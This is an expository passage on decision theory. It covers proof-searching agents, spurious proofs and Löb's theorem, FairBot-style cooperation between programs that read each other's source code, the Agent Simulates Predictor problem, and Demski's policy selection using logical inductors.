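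The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration it places outside decision theory. One-boxing then resembles keeping a promise that one would have wanted to make. This gives people who value that kind of loyalty a reason to one-box, but Newcomb's agent is supposed to care only about money.

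## Can an agent reason about its predictor without running it?

An agent that has its own source code and that of its world can search for proofs of statements of the form "if I choose *a*, the payoff is *u*", then choose the act with the highest payoff. It never runs the predictor, so the two programs cannot call each other forever. A proof can establish what a program returns without tracing its steps, much as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any particular pair.

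The proofs come from a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer can check. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search can go wrong even when there is no predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill:

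```
agent():
    search for a proof of
        "if agent() takes $5 it gets x, and
         if agent() takes $10 it gets y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: take $5
    else:                                   take $10
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. This happens partly because, in formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A describes an act the agent doesn't take.

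The other cause is Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Here P is the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can work this out from the code.
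4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, and the proof is correct only because the agent turns down the $10. Researchers call such a proof *spurious*. Rechecking the proof doesn't help, because it contains no mistake.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the sentence *s*, "If this sentence is provable, then P." If *s* is provable, the system can also prove that *s* is provable, and can combine the two to prove P. The theorem assumes that P is true if it is provable, so if *s* is provable, then P. This is what *s* states, so the system has proved *s*, and P follows.

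An agent that tries short proofs first, and acts on the first payoff it proves for each bill, takes the $10 because the correct proofs are very short. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows that this protection is fragile by adding a long computation to the part of the world program that pays the $10. The correct proof then has to deal with the computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay about as short as before. Slepnev also describes an agent that gets proofs from a separate searcher and checks each one before acting on it. A malicious searcher can still make this agent take the $5 by supplying a valid proof.

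*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) studies agents that check possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem and checks $0 first for one-boxing and $1,000 first for two-boxing. If the agent's proof system proved that the agent will not one-box, it would also prove that one-boxing pays $0. The agent would then record $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and take both boxes. A proof that the agent won't one-box would therefore ensure that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. So the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. The argument works only if the proof system can prove the order in which the agent searches.

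Giving the agent some uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it always turns left. The agent could try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results, but an unpredictable act can have different results from a predictable one. If an agent that usually one-boxes takes both boxes when the predictor couldn't foresee it, the agent gets $1,001,000, but it would be wrong to conclude that regular two-boxing pays that much.

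### An agent that cannot prove what it will do

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a version of updateless decision theory that avoids spurious proofs. It writes Newcomb's problem as a program that calls the agent twice, first for the forecast and then for the choice:

```
world():
    if agent() == "one box": opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                    opaque = 0
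    if agent() == "one box": return opaque
    else:                    return opaque + 1,000
```

The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the oracle can tell the agent whether a formal system *S* proves a given statement. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If *S* proves that the agent will not take some act, take that act immediately.
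2. For each act *a*, find a payoff *u* such that *S* proves "if agent() = *a*, then world() = *u*". If there is no such proof for some act, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to prove that this agent one-boxes. The first is that *S* proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Both facts follow from the code of `world()`, whatever `agent()` contains.

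The second lemma is that *S* proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose *S* also proved that one-boxing pays $42. One-boxing can't pay both $42 and $1,000,000, so *S* could prove that the agent doesn't one-box. But then step 1 would make the agent one-box, and *S* would have proved something false, which can't happen if *S* is sound. Step 2 therefore finds $1,000,000 and $1,000, and step 3 chooses one box.

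Step 1 is often called "playing chicken with the universe". Vladimir Nesov, who developed the model with Slepnev, had earlier phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent never has to carry out the step, because a proof that it won't take some action would make it take that action, and a sound system can't prove something false.

The rule also blocks second-guessing at its first step, "I will take one box". If *S* could prove that the agent will take one box, it could also prove that the agent won't take both, and the rule would then make the agent take both. So *S* proves neither. Levi held that a deliberating agent should not predict its own choice, and this agent's design prevents it from proving such a prediction.

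Other reasoners can still know what the agent will do. Slepnev's argument shows that it one-boxes if *S* is sound, which *S* cannot prove about itself. A predictor that assumes *S* is sound can therefore forecast the choice correctly. Unlike Ismael's machine, which defied any forecast it received, this agent is programmed to defy only proofs in *S*.

Nesov calls this kind of step diagonal, after the argument that no ordinary program can determine which programs halt. If such a program existed, another program could use it to predict whether it would itself halt, then do the opposite. Nesov also found a finite version that needs no oracle. The agent searches for proofs for a set number of steps and acts contrary to any prediction of its action that it finds.

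To see how long that search must be, let *L* be a length that covers the correct proofs about the payoffs, which depend only on the world's code. If a spurious proof of length *L* or less showed that one-boxing pays $0, combining it with the correct proof would give a proof, only a little longer than 2*L*, that the agent doesn't one-box. So if the agent guards against all such proofs up to that length, it will reach the correct payoffs before any spurious ones. The programmer has to know *L* in advance.

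Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents he studies, only one kind of search order guarantees the best available payoff in every problem. The agent must check the highest possible payoff first for every act. A proof that it won't take an act would then make that act look as good as possible, which gives the agent the same protection as Slepnev's diagonal step.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious equivalent is to take any act with probability zero, but this may raise the probability only to something infinitely small.

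Functional decision theory needs someone to supply a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure. Slepnev's agent makes some progress on this difficulty by finding the dependence in the code. If someone disguised the predictor's copy of the agent, the agent could still one-box as long as *S* could prove the disguised world program equivalent to the original.

Slepnev's model gives a two-boxer no new reason to one-box. Its agent one-boxes because a proof that starts from "agent() returns one box" has to use that answer in both calls, the forecast and the actual choice. A CDT agent would change only the second call and keep the forecast fixed. The model makes the rule of changing both calls together precise enough to run on an oracle, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

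### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Step 2 often fails when two different agents reason about each other, because some act may have no provable payoff. Yudkowsky described the regress that arises in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent of his kind doesn't cooperate just because it expects the other player to, since defecting has a higher payoff if the other player would cooperate regardless. It cooperates only if the other player's cooperation depends on its own, and the other player does the same. So each player's choice depends on the other's, which depends on its own, and so on. Identical players can end the regress because they know they will choose alike, but players with different programs need another way to end it.

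*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that a simple program called FairBot avoids this kind of regress when the players can read each other's source code.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that
       opponent cooperates with FairBot: cooperate
    else:                                defect
```

Two FairBots seem bound to defect, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. But let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

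1. If A is provable, then B. If B is provable, then A. (This is how the programs work.)
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.

By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem makes the five-and-ten agent take the smaller bill, but here it leads both players to cooperate, which is better for each than mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof of this result. FairBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and with versions written in other programming languages. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

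FairBot resembles the copier and defects when it finds no proof. Two FairBots nevertheless cooperate, while two copiers with a depth limit and a default of defecting would both defect. The outcome depends on what each program tries to prove. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. They give both programs the same limit on proof length and the same proof system, which treats cooperating and defecting symmetrically.

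| First program | Second program | First chooses | Second chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Mirror image | Mirror image | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Mirror image | Defect | Cooperate |

The first two results hold only if the limit is large enough. The second follows from the first, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs also swaps the outcome. Two programs that seem more trusting than FairBot therefore defect against each other.

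The third result holds at any limit. Swapping the acts turns each program into the other, so they must choose differently. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had listed this pairing among ten open problems about such programs. The paper also applies the same theory to human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws.

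FairBot doesn't fully meet Yudkowsky's condition, because it cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

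Barasz and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma with shared source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box, and the agent one-boxes only if it can prove that the box is full. The argument used for FairBot then shows that the box is full and the agent one-boxes. As with random stopping, this helps only agents already willing to reciprocate. The best replier would take both boxes if it could prove that the opaque box is full.

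### Programs with limited time

FairBot, as defined above, may search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of up to *k* characters and has FairBot defect if it finds no proof that the other program cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first. Most expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

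Critch proves that they cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement *p*(*k*) about the number *k*. Suppose the system proves, for all *k*:

if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)

Then, if *f* grows fast enough, the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For FairBot, *p*(*k*) is "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate" and *f*(*k*) is *k*. In an efficient proof system, *f* only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write *k*.

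The proof fits within the limit because it uses a general argument instead of following the two searches step by step. That argument has a fixed length and covers every *k* above the threshold, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*. If *k* is 10¹⁰⁰, for example, it has only 333 binary digits, while the programs can read proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

Nobody has calculated how large the limit *k* has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests finding the smallest limit that works for two specific programs in a simple proof system. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation result with the proof assistant Lean, but the theorem is about large enough limits, which a real computer might not be able to reach. Barasz and colleagues said that their results did not yet imply that intelligent,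 rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

All these results also depend on readable source code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability distribution over which program their opponent might be. One version of FairBot cooperates when enough of the probability falls on provable cooperators, so a defector that looks like one of them can exploit it. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcome in which neither player randomises is mutual defection, as in the ordinary game. A Newcomb agent that knows only that the predictor is usually right has no code to reason about, so it can't use these proofs.

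The proof systems must also prove only true statements. If FairBot's system could prove a false statement about an opponent, FairBot might cooperate with a defector, and Slepnev's second lemma would fail for the same reason. FairBots that use different proof systems can still cooperate if a suitable weaker system underlies both. Critch's theorem also allows the two sides to have different search limits, as long as both are above the threshold. It gives no guarantee when only one side can search far enough to find the proof.

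## Why can more computing power leave the agent poorer?

In a Newcomb problem called Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), an agent ends up $999,000 poorer because it can search for proofs much further than its predictor can. This is surprising because the extra capacity ought to help, or at worst make no difference, since the agent could leave it unused.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed ASP in April 2010, distilling it from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can run the predictor's whole program before it chooses. The predictor can't run the agent's program. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. Drescher's argument goes as follows:

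1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out what the forecast is.
2. It now gives that forecast a probability of 1, which stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice.
3. The opaque box therefore has the same contents under either choice, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more and the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can work through lines 1 to 3 without simulating anything, because they lead to two-boxing whichever forecast it makes. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

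The agent that can compute the forecast gets $1,000. An agent too weak to compute it could have treated the forecast as depending on its own procedure, taken one box and got the million, provided the predictor could foresee that choice.

Under functional decision theory, introspection doesn't weaken the link between the agent's procedure and the forecast, but here computing the forecast removes it.

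UDT 1.1 copes with a transparent box because it chooses its policy before it looks. This doesn't help in ASP, where the agent derives the forecast from source code it already had rather than observing it. When UDT compares policies, it sets aside observations but still uses the results of calculations, including this forecast.

The agent takes both boxes, the predictor forecasts that it will, and the agent's simulation correctly shows this forecast. These facts are consistent, though some readers thought the story contradicted itself because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the forecast as fixed. Unlike Scriven's contrapredictive agent, this agent isn't trying to defy the predictor. It would take both boxes after either forecast, which is why such a weak predictor can forecast its choice correctly.

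### Slepnev's model

Slepnev turned the story into a pair of proof-searching programs in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The predictor searches for a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent searches much further and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. The predictor also has an axiom that the agent lacks, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The predictor can then reason like this:

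1. The agent's search is long enough to trace the predictor's program, so the agent will prove that the opaque box contains some amount *X*.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays *X* and that two-boxing pays *X* + $1,000.
3. It would one-box only if it had also proved some higher payoff for one-boxing. Together with line 2, that would prove that it doesn't one-box.
4. If it one-boxed anyway, its system could also prove that it did, by tracing the program. The system would then be inconsistent, so the agent must take both boxes.

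One commenter called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair "epistemic advantage". The programmer can't remove this advantage by giving the agent a matching axiom about the predictor, because each system could then prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. Without its extra axiom, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent would do.

Another commenter objected that the problem doesn't specify what happens when the predictor finds no proof. The natural repair is to have the predictor fill the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. This makes the predictor resemble FairBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will. But the agent, which is not a FairBot, still compares payoffs after tracing the predictor, so it takes both boxes.

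### Stronger axioms against a longer search

A later pair of models shows more exactly what goes wrong. One side uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the other uses the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) but can search further. ZFC proves that PA is sound, but PA cannot prove even that ZFC is consistent.

In both models, the agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or that it will take both, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one.

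| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's search | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* | PA, proofs of any length |
| Predictor's search | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length *N* |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Winnings | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both results use the same lemma. Take a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that it finishes within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

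the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1

"Short" here means a length that grows roughly with the number of digits in the step limit. The "if" half holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound. The "only if" half holds because a complete record of the program's run amounts to a PA proof of its result. That record may be enormous, but the ZFC proof only has to show that it exists.

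When the agent has the stronger axioms, the lemma applies to the agent's own program, which has a limited search:

1. ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, which is what the predictor is looking for.
2. So ZFC has a short proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
3. The agent can't find a better offer first. If it proved that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would take both boxes, the predictor would foresee this, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC would have proved something false about a finite calculation, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000.
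4. The agent therefore takes one box. Its search is finite, so PA proves this too, and the predictor fills the box.

When the agent has the longer search, the lemma applies to the predictor's program instead. It implies that PA proves the forecast, whatever the forecast is, so the agent will find it. The predictor can consider both possibilities:

| Forecast | Best payoff the agent can prove | Agent's choice |
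|---|---|---|
| One box | Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Both boxes | Two-boxing pays $1,000 | Both boxes |

This argument is short enough for the predictor to find in ZFC, so the predictor proves that the agent will two-box and leaves the box empty.

To one-box, the simulating agent would have to prove in PA that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor proves it within the limit. Neither half of the lemma's proof works here. The first half, that the agent one-boxes if the predictor proves it, relies on trusting ZFC, which PA can't justify. For the converse, a record of the agent's run would have to fit within the predictor's limit, but the agent's search has no limit.

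This agent proves that one-boxing would pay $0 but doesn't prove that it would pay $1,000,000. The $0 seems to follow simply from the box being empty, but the box is empty only because the agent reasons this way. One could still argue that the agent is right to two-box, since its axioms give it no grounds for trusting the predictor.

The problem remains even when both sides can search without limit. In another version, the weaker party has an oracle that tells it what ZFC can prove. The stronger party's oracle tells it what PA can prove when given, as extra axioms, every true statement that some mechanically checkable property holds for all whole numbers. An agent with the ZFC oracle one-boxes and gets the million. If the agent and predictor swap oracles, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. However much computing power both sides have, the outcome depends on which one can work out the other's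 result outright.

### A bargaining game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a similar advantage backfires. A human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. So the human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for 1.

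| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |

Nine is the highest safe demand. Against a 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage, although neither player sees the other's number before writing. The human chooses without simulating the agent, and the agent then adapts to that choice. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates the game for any two agents, so neither has to be human.

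The agent could refuse to adapt and write 5 regardless. A human who understood this would also write 5, and the agent would get $5 instead of $1. But a human who misjudged the agent and wrote 9 would leave both with nothing. Two drivers in a game of chicken have the same problem. The first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it, they crash. The rule "commit first and let the other adapt" can't work for both players, because it requires one of them to adapt.

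### Is the problem fair?

ASP seems unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the outcome can depend on how the agent reaches its decision. Suppose two agents both take one box, one after a brief argument and the other after simulating the predictor and disregarding the result. The predictor may be able to follow only the brief argument, so the agents can receive different amounts for the same choice.

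LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a discussion of whether this makes the problem unfair. One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* called the problem ill-posed. In the commenter's scheme, a strategy turns observations into decisions, and a decision theory takes a description of the world and produces a strategy. The predictor is part of the world, so it may examine the agent's strategy but not the theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor breaks this rule because it relies on knowing the theory.

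This tidy way of sorting problems excludes a common kind of prediction. People often forecast what others will do from a rough idea of how they think. Dai has defended ASP on similar grounds. He considers a problem fair if it captures something about real problems, and he thinks ASP captures part of what happens in bargaining. He also sees no reason why a theory that handles ASP must do worse elsewhere. If one theory did well on problems like ASP and another did well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and use the appropriate theory. But working that out also takes computation, and the agent would have to use little enough that the predictor could still follow its reasoning.

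Slepnev has identified three classes of problem that are fair to UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP doesn't translate into any of them, and he agrees that it seems unfair in spirit. He has not found a fair class of ordinary programs without oracles.

Repetition might make the problem fairer. If the predictor learns from many earlier rounds, its prediction depends only on the agent's pattern of choices, not on how the agent made them. This doesn't help an agent that plays once against a predictor with no record to learn from.

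ASP is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but that is a weak excuse for losing the million. The predictor will fill the box for any agent it can prove will one-box, unlike a predictor that rewards only agents who choose the alphabetically first option. An agent can control how long it thinks as well as which boxes it takes, so one could widen the class of fair problems to include those where the payoff depends on both. An agent's success throughout this wider class would depend on whether it can tell when to stop thinking.

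### Too early or too late to stop

A proof-based agent of Slepnev's kind can't follow the obvious advice to stop thinking early and take one box. It takes the act with the highest payoff it has proved, and its program contains no step for disregarding a proof it has found. This is so even if it proves that relying on a long proof will earn it only $1,000.

Suppose the predictor reasons in PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent, and fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing within its time limit. The agent reasons in PA and has far more time. If a programmer cut off the agent's search well before the predictor's limit, the agent could reason that one-boxing would have a short proof, which the predictor would find. The agent wouldn't need to know whether the extra axiom was true, because the predictor only has to find the proof. The agent would find no higher payoff, so it would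 take one box and get the million.

A fixed cut-off would handicap the agent in problems where longer thought helps, so the agent needs to judge for itself when to stop. It would have to prove two things at the same moment:

- If it stops now and one-boxes, the predictor will be able to prove that it does.
- If it goes on thinking, it will get at most $1,000.

The agent can satisfy the first condition only while its reasoning is short enough for the predictor to follow. To satisfy the second, it must be confident that the predictor never proves anything false within its limit. Otherwise the predictor might wrongly prove that an agent will one-box, and that agent could collect $1,001,000 by waiting.

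The bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that the agent can ever meet both conditions at once. If a proof system had a short general proof that every statement provable within a certain length is true, then by the theorem it could also prove false statements. The agent therefore can't expect to find a short argument that the predictor's whole search is reliable. It may have to check the search's results itself, and by then it will have thought for too long to remain predictable.

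In a simpler problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for *N* steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. Suppose *N* is a random number with 1,000 digits. The predictor's program has to contain *N*, which takes about 3,300 binary digits, and a proof about the program has to quote it. Going through every string of that length takes roughly *N* steps, so an agent that searches for proofs in order of length runs out of time before it reaches the right one.

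The agent can succeed if *N* is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. The proof can then be short while the time limit is enormous. An agent that tracks its own running time can find the proof and take one box before the limit. An agent with a halting oracle also succeeds if *N* is large enough, because each answer from the oracle takes only one step.

Nesov tried to adapt his diagonal step to ASP. The agent would spend a limited time checking whether it could prove that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and would take both boxes if it could. A sound predictor would then never forecast one-boxing if the agent could prove that forecast within the time limit. The agent might still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, which would be enough for it to choose one box. But the check has to be short enough for the predictor to follow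 and long enough for the agent to find this conditional proof. Nesov suggested this approach but did not prove that it works.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Alex Mennen's *An Approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor Problem* (announced in the May 2016 newsletter of MIRI, a research institute) uses logical uncertainty, which means the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved. It can therefore consider the predictor's stronger axioms probably consistent, even though it can't prove that they are.

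Mennen had no proof that the resulting agent always one-boxes. Suppose that the agent expects to one-box and asks what it would mean if it took both boxes. One explanation is that it had blundered, and another is that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent will one-box, so a predictor that looks for such a proof would fill the box regardless. Let *p* be the probability of inconsistency, given that the agent two-boxes. If the box is otherwise empty, two-boxing is worth:

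*p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000

This exceeds $1,000,000 when *p* is above 0.999. The agent therefore takes both boxes if it thinks an inconsistency in the predictor's axioms is more than about a thousand times as likely as a blunder, even if it considers both very unlikely.

So the algorithm seems to work only for an agent that doesn't trust itself too much. Mennen acknowledged that this would be disastrous in sequential decision problems, where an agent has to rely on its own later choices. He wanted to replace the expected value given an act with something closer to a logical counterfactual, but had no coherent way to specify it.

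## How much should the agent work out before it fixes its policy?

An agent in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) loses the million if it computes the forecast before settling on a policy. But an agent that settles on a policy before computing anything has no sensible beliefs to base it on. Demski (2017) proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent thinks briefly, fixes a policy, and then thinks for much longer, with the policy determining how it uses the results.

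### Beliefs that improve with computing time

This procedure needs probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out yet. Demski gets them from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. It simulates a market in mathematical statements. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. A theorem prover gradually settles the contracts. The traders are programs with limited running time, and the algorithm sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

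For example, take a long series of digits of pi that nobody has computed, and suppose half of them are even. If the price of "this digit is even" stayed at 60 cents, a trader could sell a contract on every digit and gain an average of 10 cents on each, so the price must move towards 50 cents. Once the theorem prover proves that a particular digit is even, the price of that contract rises to $1.

Logical inductors also make ASP simpler. In the proof-based versions, the predictor had stronger axioms and the agent had a longer search. Given enough time, a logical inductor learns to trust stronger axioms than its own, so the agent and predictor differ only in how long each can run.

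### Choosing a policy early

Let *n* be the agent's full running time and *f*(*n*) a much shorter time, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent then does the following:

1. Run the logical inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Use these early beliefs to estimate the payoff of each policy on a list, given that the agent adopts it. Adopt the best one.
3. Run the inductor for the full *n* steps.
4. Apply the policy to the resulting beliefs, and perform the act it returns.

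In symbols:

policy = the *p* that maximises E*f*(*n*)(*U* given policy = *p*)

action = policy(P*n*)

E*f*(*n*) is the expected value according to the early beliefs, P*n* is the full beliefs, and *U* is the payoff. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm and *n* is about a million, the agent chooses its policy after 20 steps. The policy can be as simple as "take one box", or it can be "take whichever act looks best by the full beliefs".

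The early market may not yet trade in statements long enough to mention *n*, so the agent has to choose a single policy for all *n* that share the same *f*(*n*). If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded down, the agent uses the policy it chooses after 20 steps for every *n* from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Demski expects this to do little harm, because the policy can later consult beliefs about the actual *n*.

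The list of policies has to grow with *n*, or it might never include the best one. If it grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will probably be one the agent has overrated. Traders could correct this by betting against the top-ranked policies, but only if they can identify them in time. Demski thought that some rate of growth would work, but did not calculate the rate.

Demski's agent treats the results of its later calculations much as UDT 1.1 treats observations, as something for the policy to respond to.

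Choosing early also helps with the impossible suppositions that cause problems for functional decision theory. After *f*(*n*) steps, the agent doesn't yet know which policy it will adopt, so it can consider each one without supposing anything it can refute. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* presents this as a substitute for logical counterfactuals. The agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as in EDT, but takes them from an earlier stage of its thinking. There is then no single correct answer to what would have happened if its procedure had returned something else, because the answer depends on which earlier stage the agent uses.

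### Why this agent takes one box

Suppose the predictor in ASP runs a logical inductor for *g*(*n*) steps, fewer than *n*, and fills the opaque box if it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent one-boxing. Let *f*(*n*) be much smaller than *g*(*n*).

1. After *f*(*n*) steps, the agent can't yet compute the forecast. It expects the forecast to match its policy, so it values one-boxing at about $1,000,000 and two-boxing at about $1,000.
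2. It adopts the policy of one-boxing.
3. The predictor has time to reproduce lines 1 and 2. It finds the policy and fills the box.
4. By step *n*, the agent knows that the box is full. Its policy still tells it to take only that box.

The result depends on when the first stage ends:

| First stage | Early beliefs about the forecast | Policy | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short for sensible beliefs | Arbitrary | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
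| Sensible beliefs, but too short to compute the forecast | It will match the policy | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Long enough to compute the forecast | Already known | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Demski's claim is about what happens as *n* grows. The predictor eventually learns to forecast a consistent one-boxer correctly, but it may make mistakes at first.

The 95% cut-off lets the agent gain slightly by randomizing. If it one-boxes with a probability of 96%, the predictor still fills the box, and the agent averages $1,000,000 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $1,000,040. The agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee, or the predictor will leave the box empty whenever the agent is going to take both. Randomizing no longer helps if the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence. An agent that one-boxes with probability *q* then averages *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*)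 × $1,000, which is highest when *q* is 1.

Two other cases show what the early choice achieves. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin, the agent adopts a policy of paying if *f*(*n*) is too short to compute the digit. In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% probability of a disaster that would cost the agent $1,000,000. An honest predictor demands $1,000 by letter if either the disaster has struck or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there has been no disaster.

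| Policy | When the letter arrives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | If there is no disaster | $10,990 |
| Refuse | If there is a disaster | $10,000 |

The disaster is equally likely under either policy, so Demski's agent refuses. It doesn't simply give predictors whatever they want.

An agent can also learn facts too early. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it doesn't yet know whether it exists, it adopts a policy of planting. But if its starting axioms describe the agent itself or include its sensory data, it could infer that it exists before choosing a policy, and then see no reason to plant.

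### Exploration that the predictor can foresee

An agent may never discover that it is wrong about a policy it never tries. Demski's agent therefore explores by occasionally adopting a policy at random. This solves the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that sometimes takes the $10 can't go on believing that the $10 is worth nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, however, unpredictable exploration gives misleading results:

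| Usual choice, and so the forecast | Usual winnings | Act tried without warning | Winnings from trying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,000 | One box | $0 |
| One box | $1,000,000 | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

In both rows, two-boxing seems to be worth $1,000 more, which is its value when the choice doesn't affect the forecast. To learn what being a predictable one-boxer is worth, the agent has to try one-boxing when the predictor can foresee its choice. It would then get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

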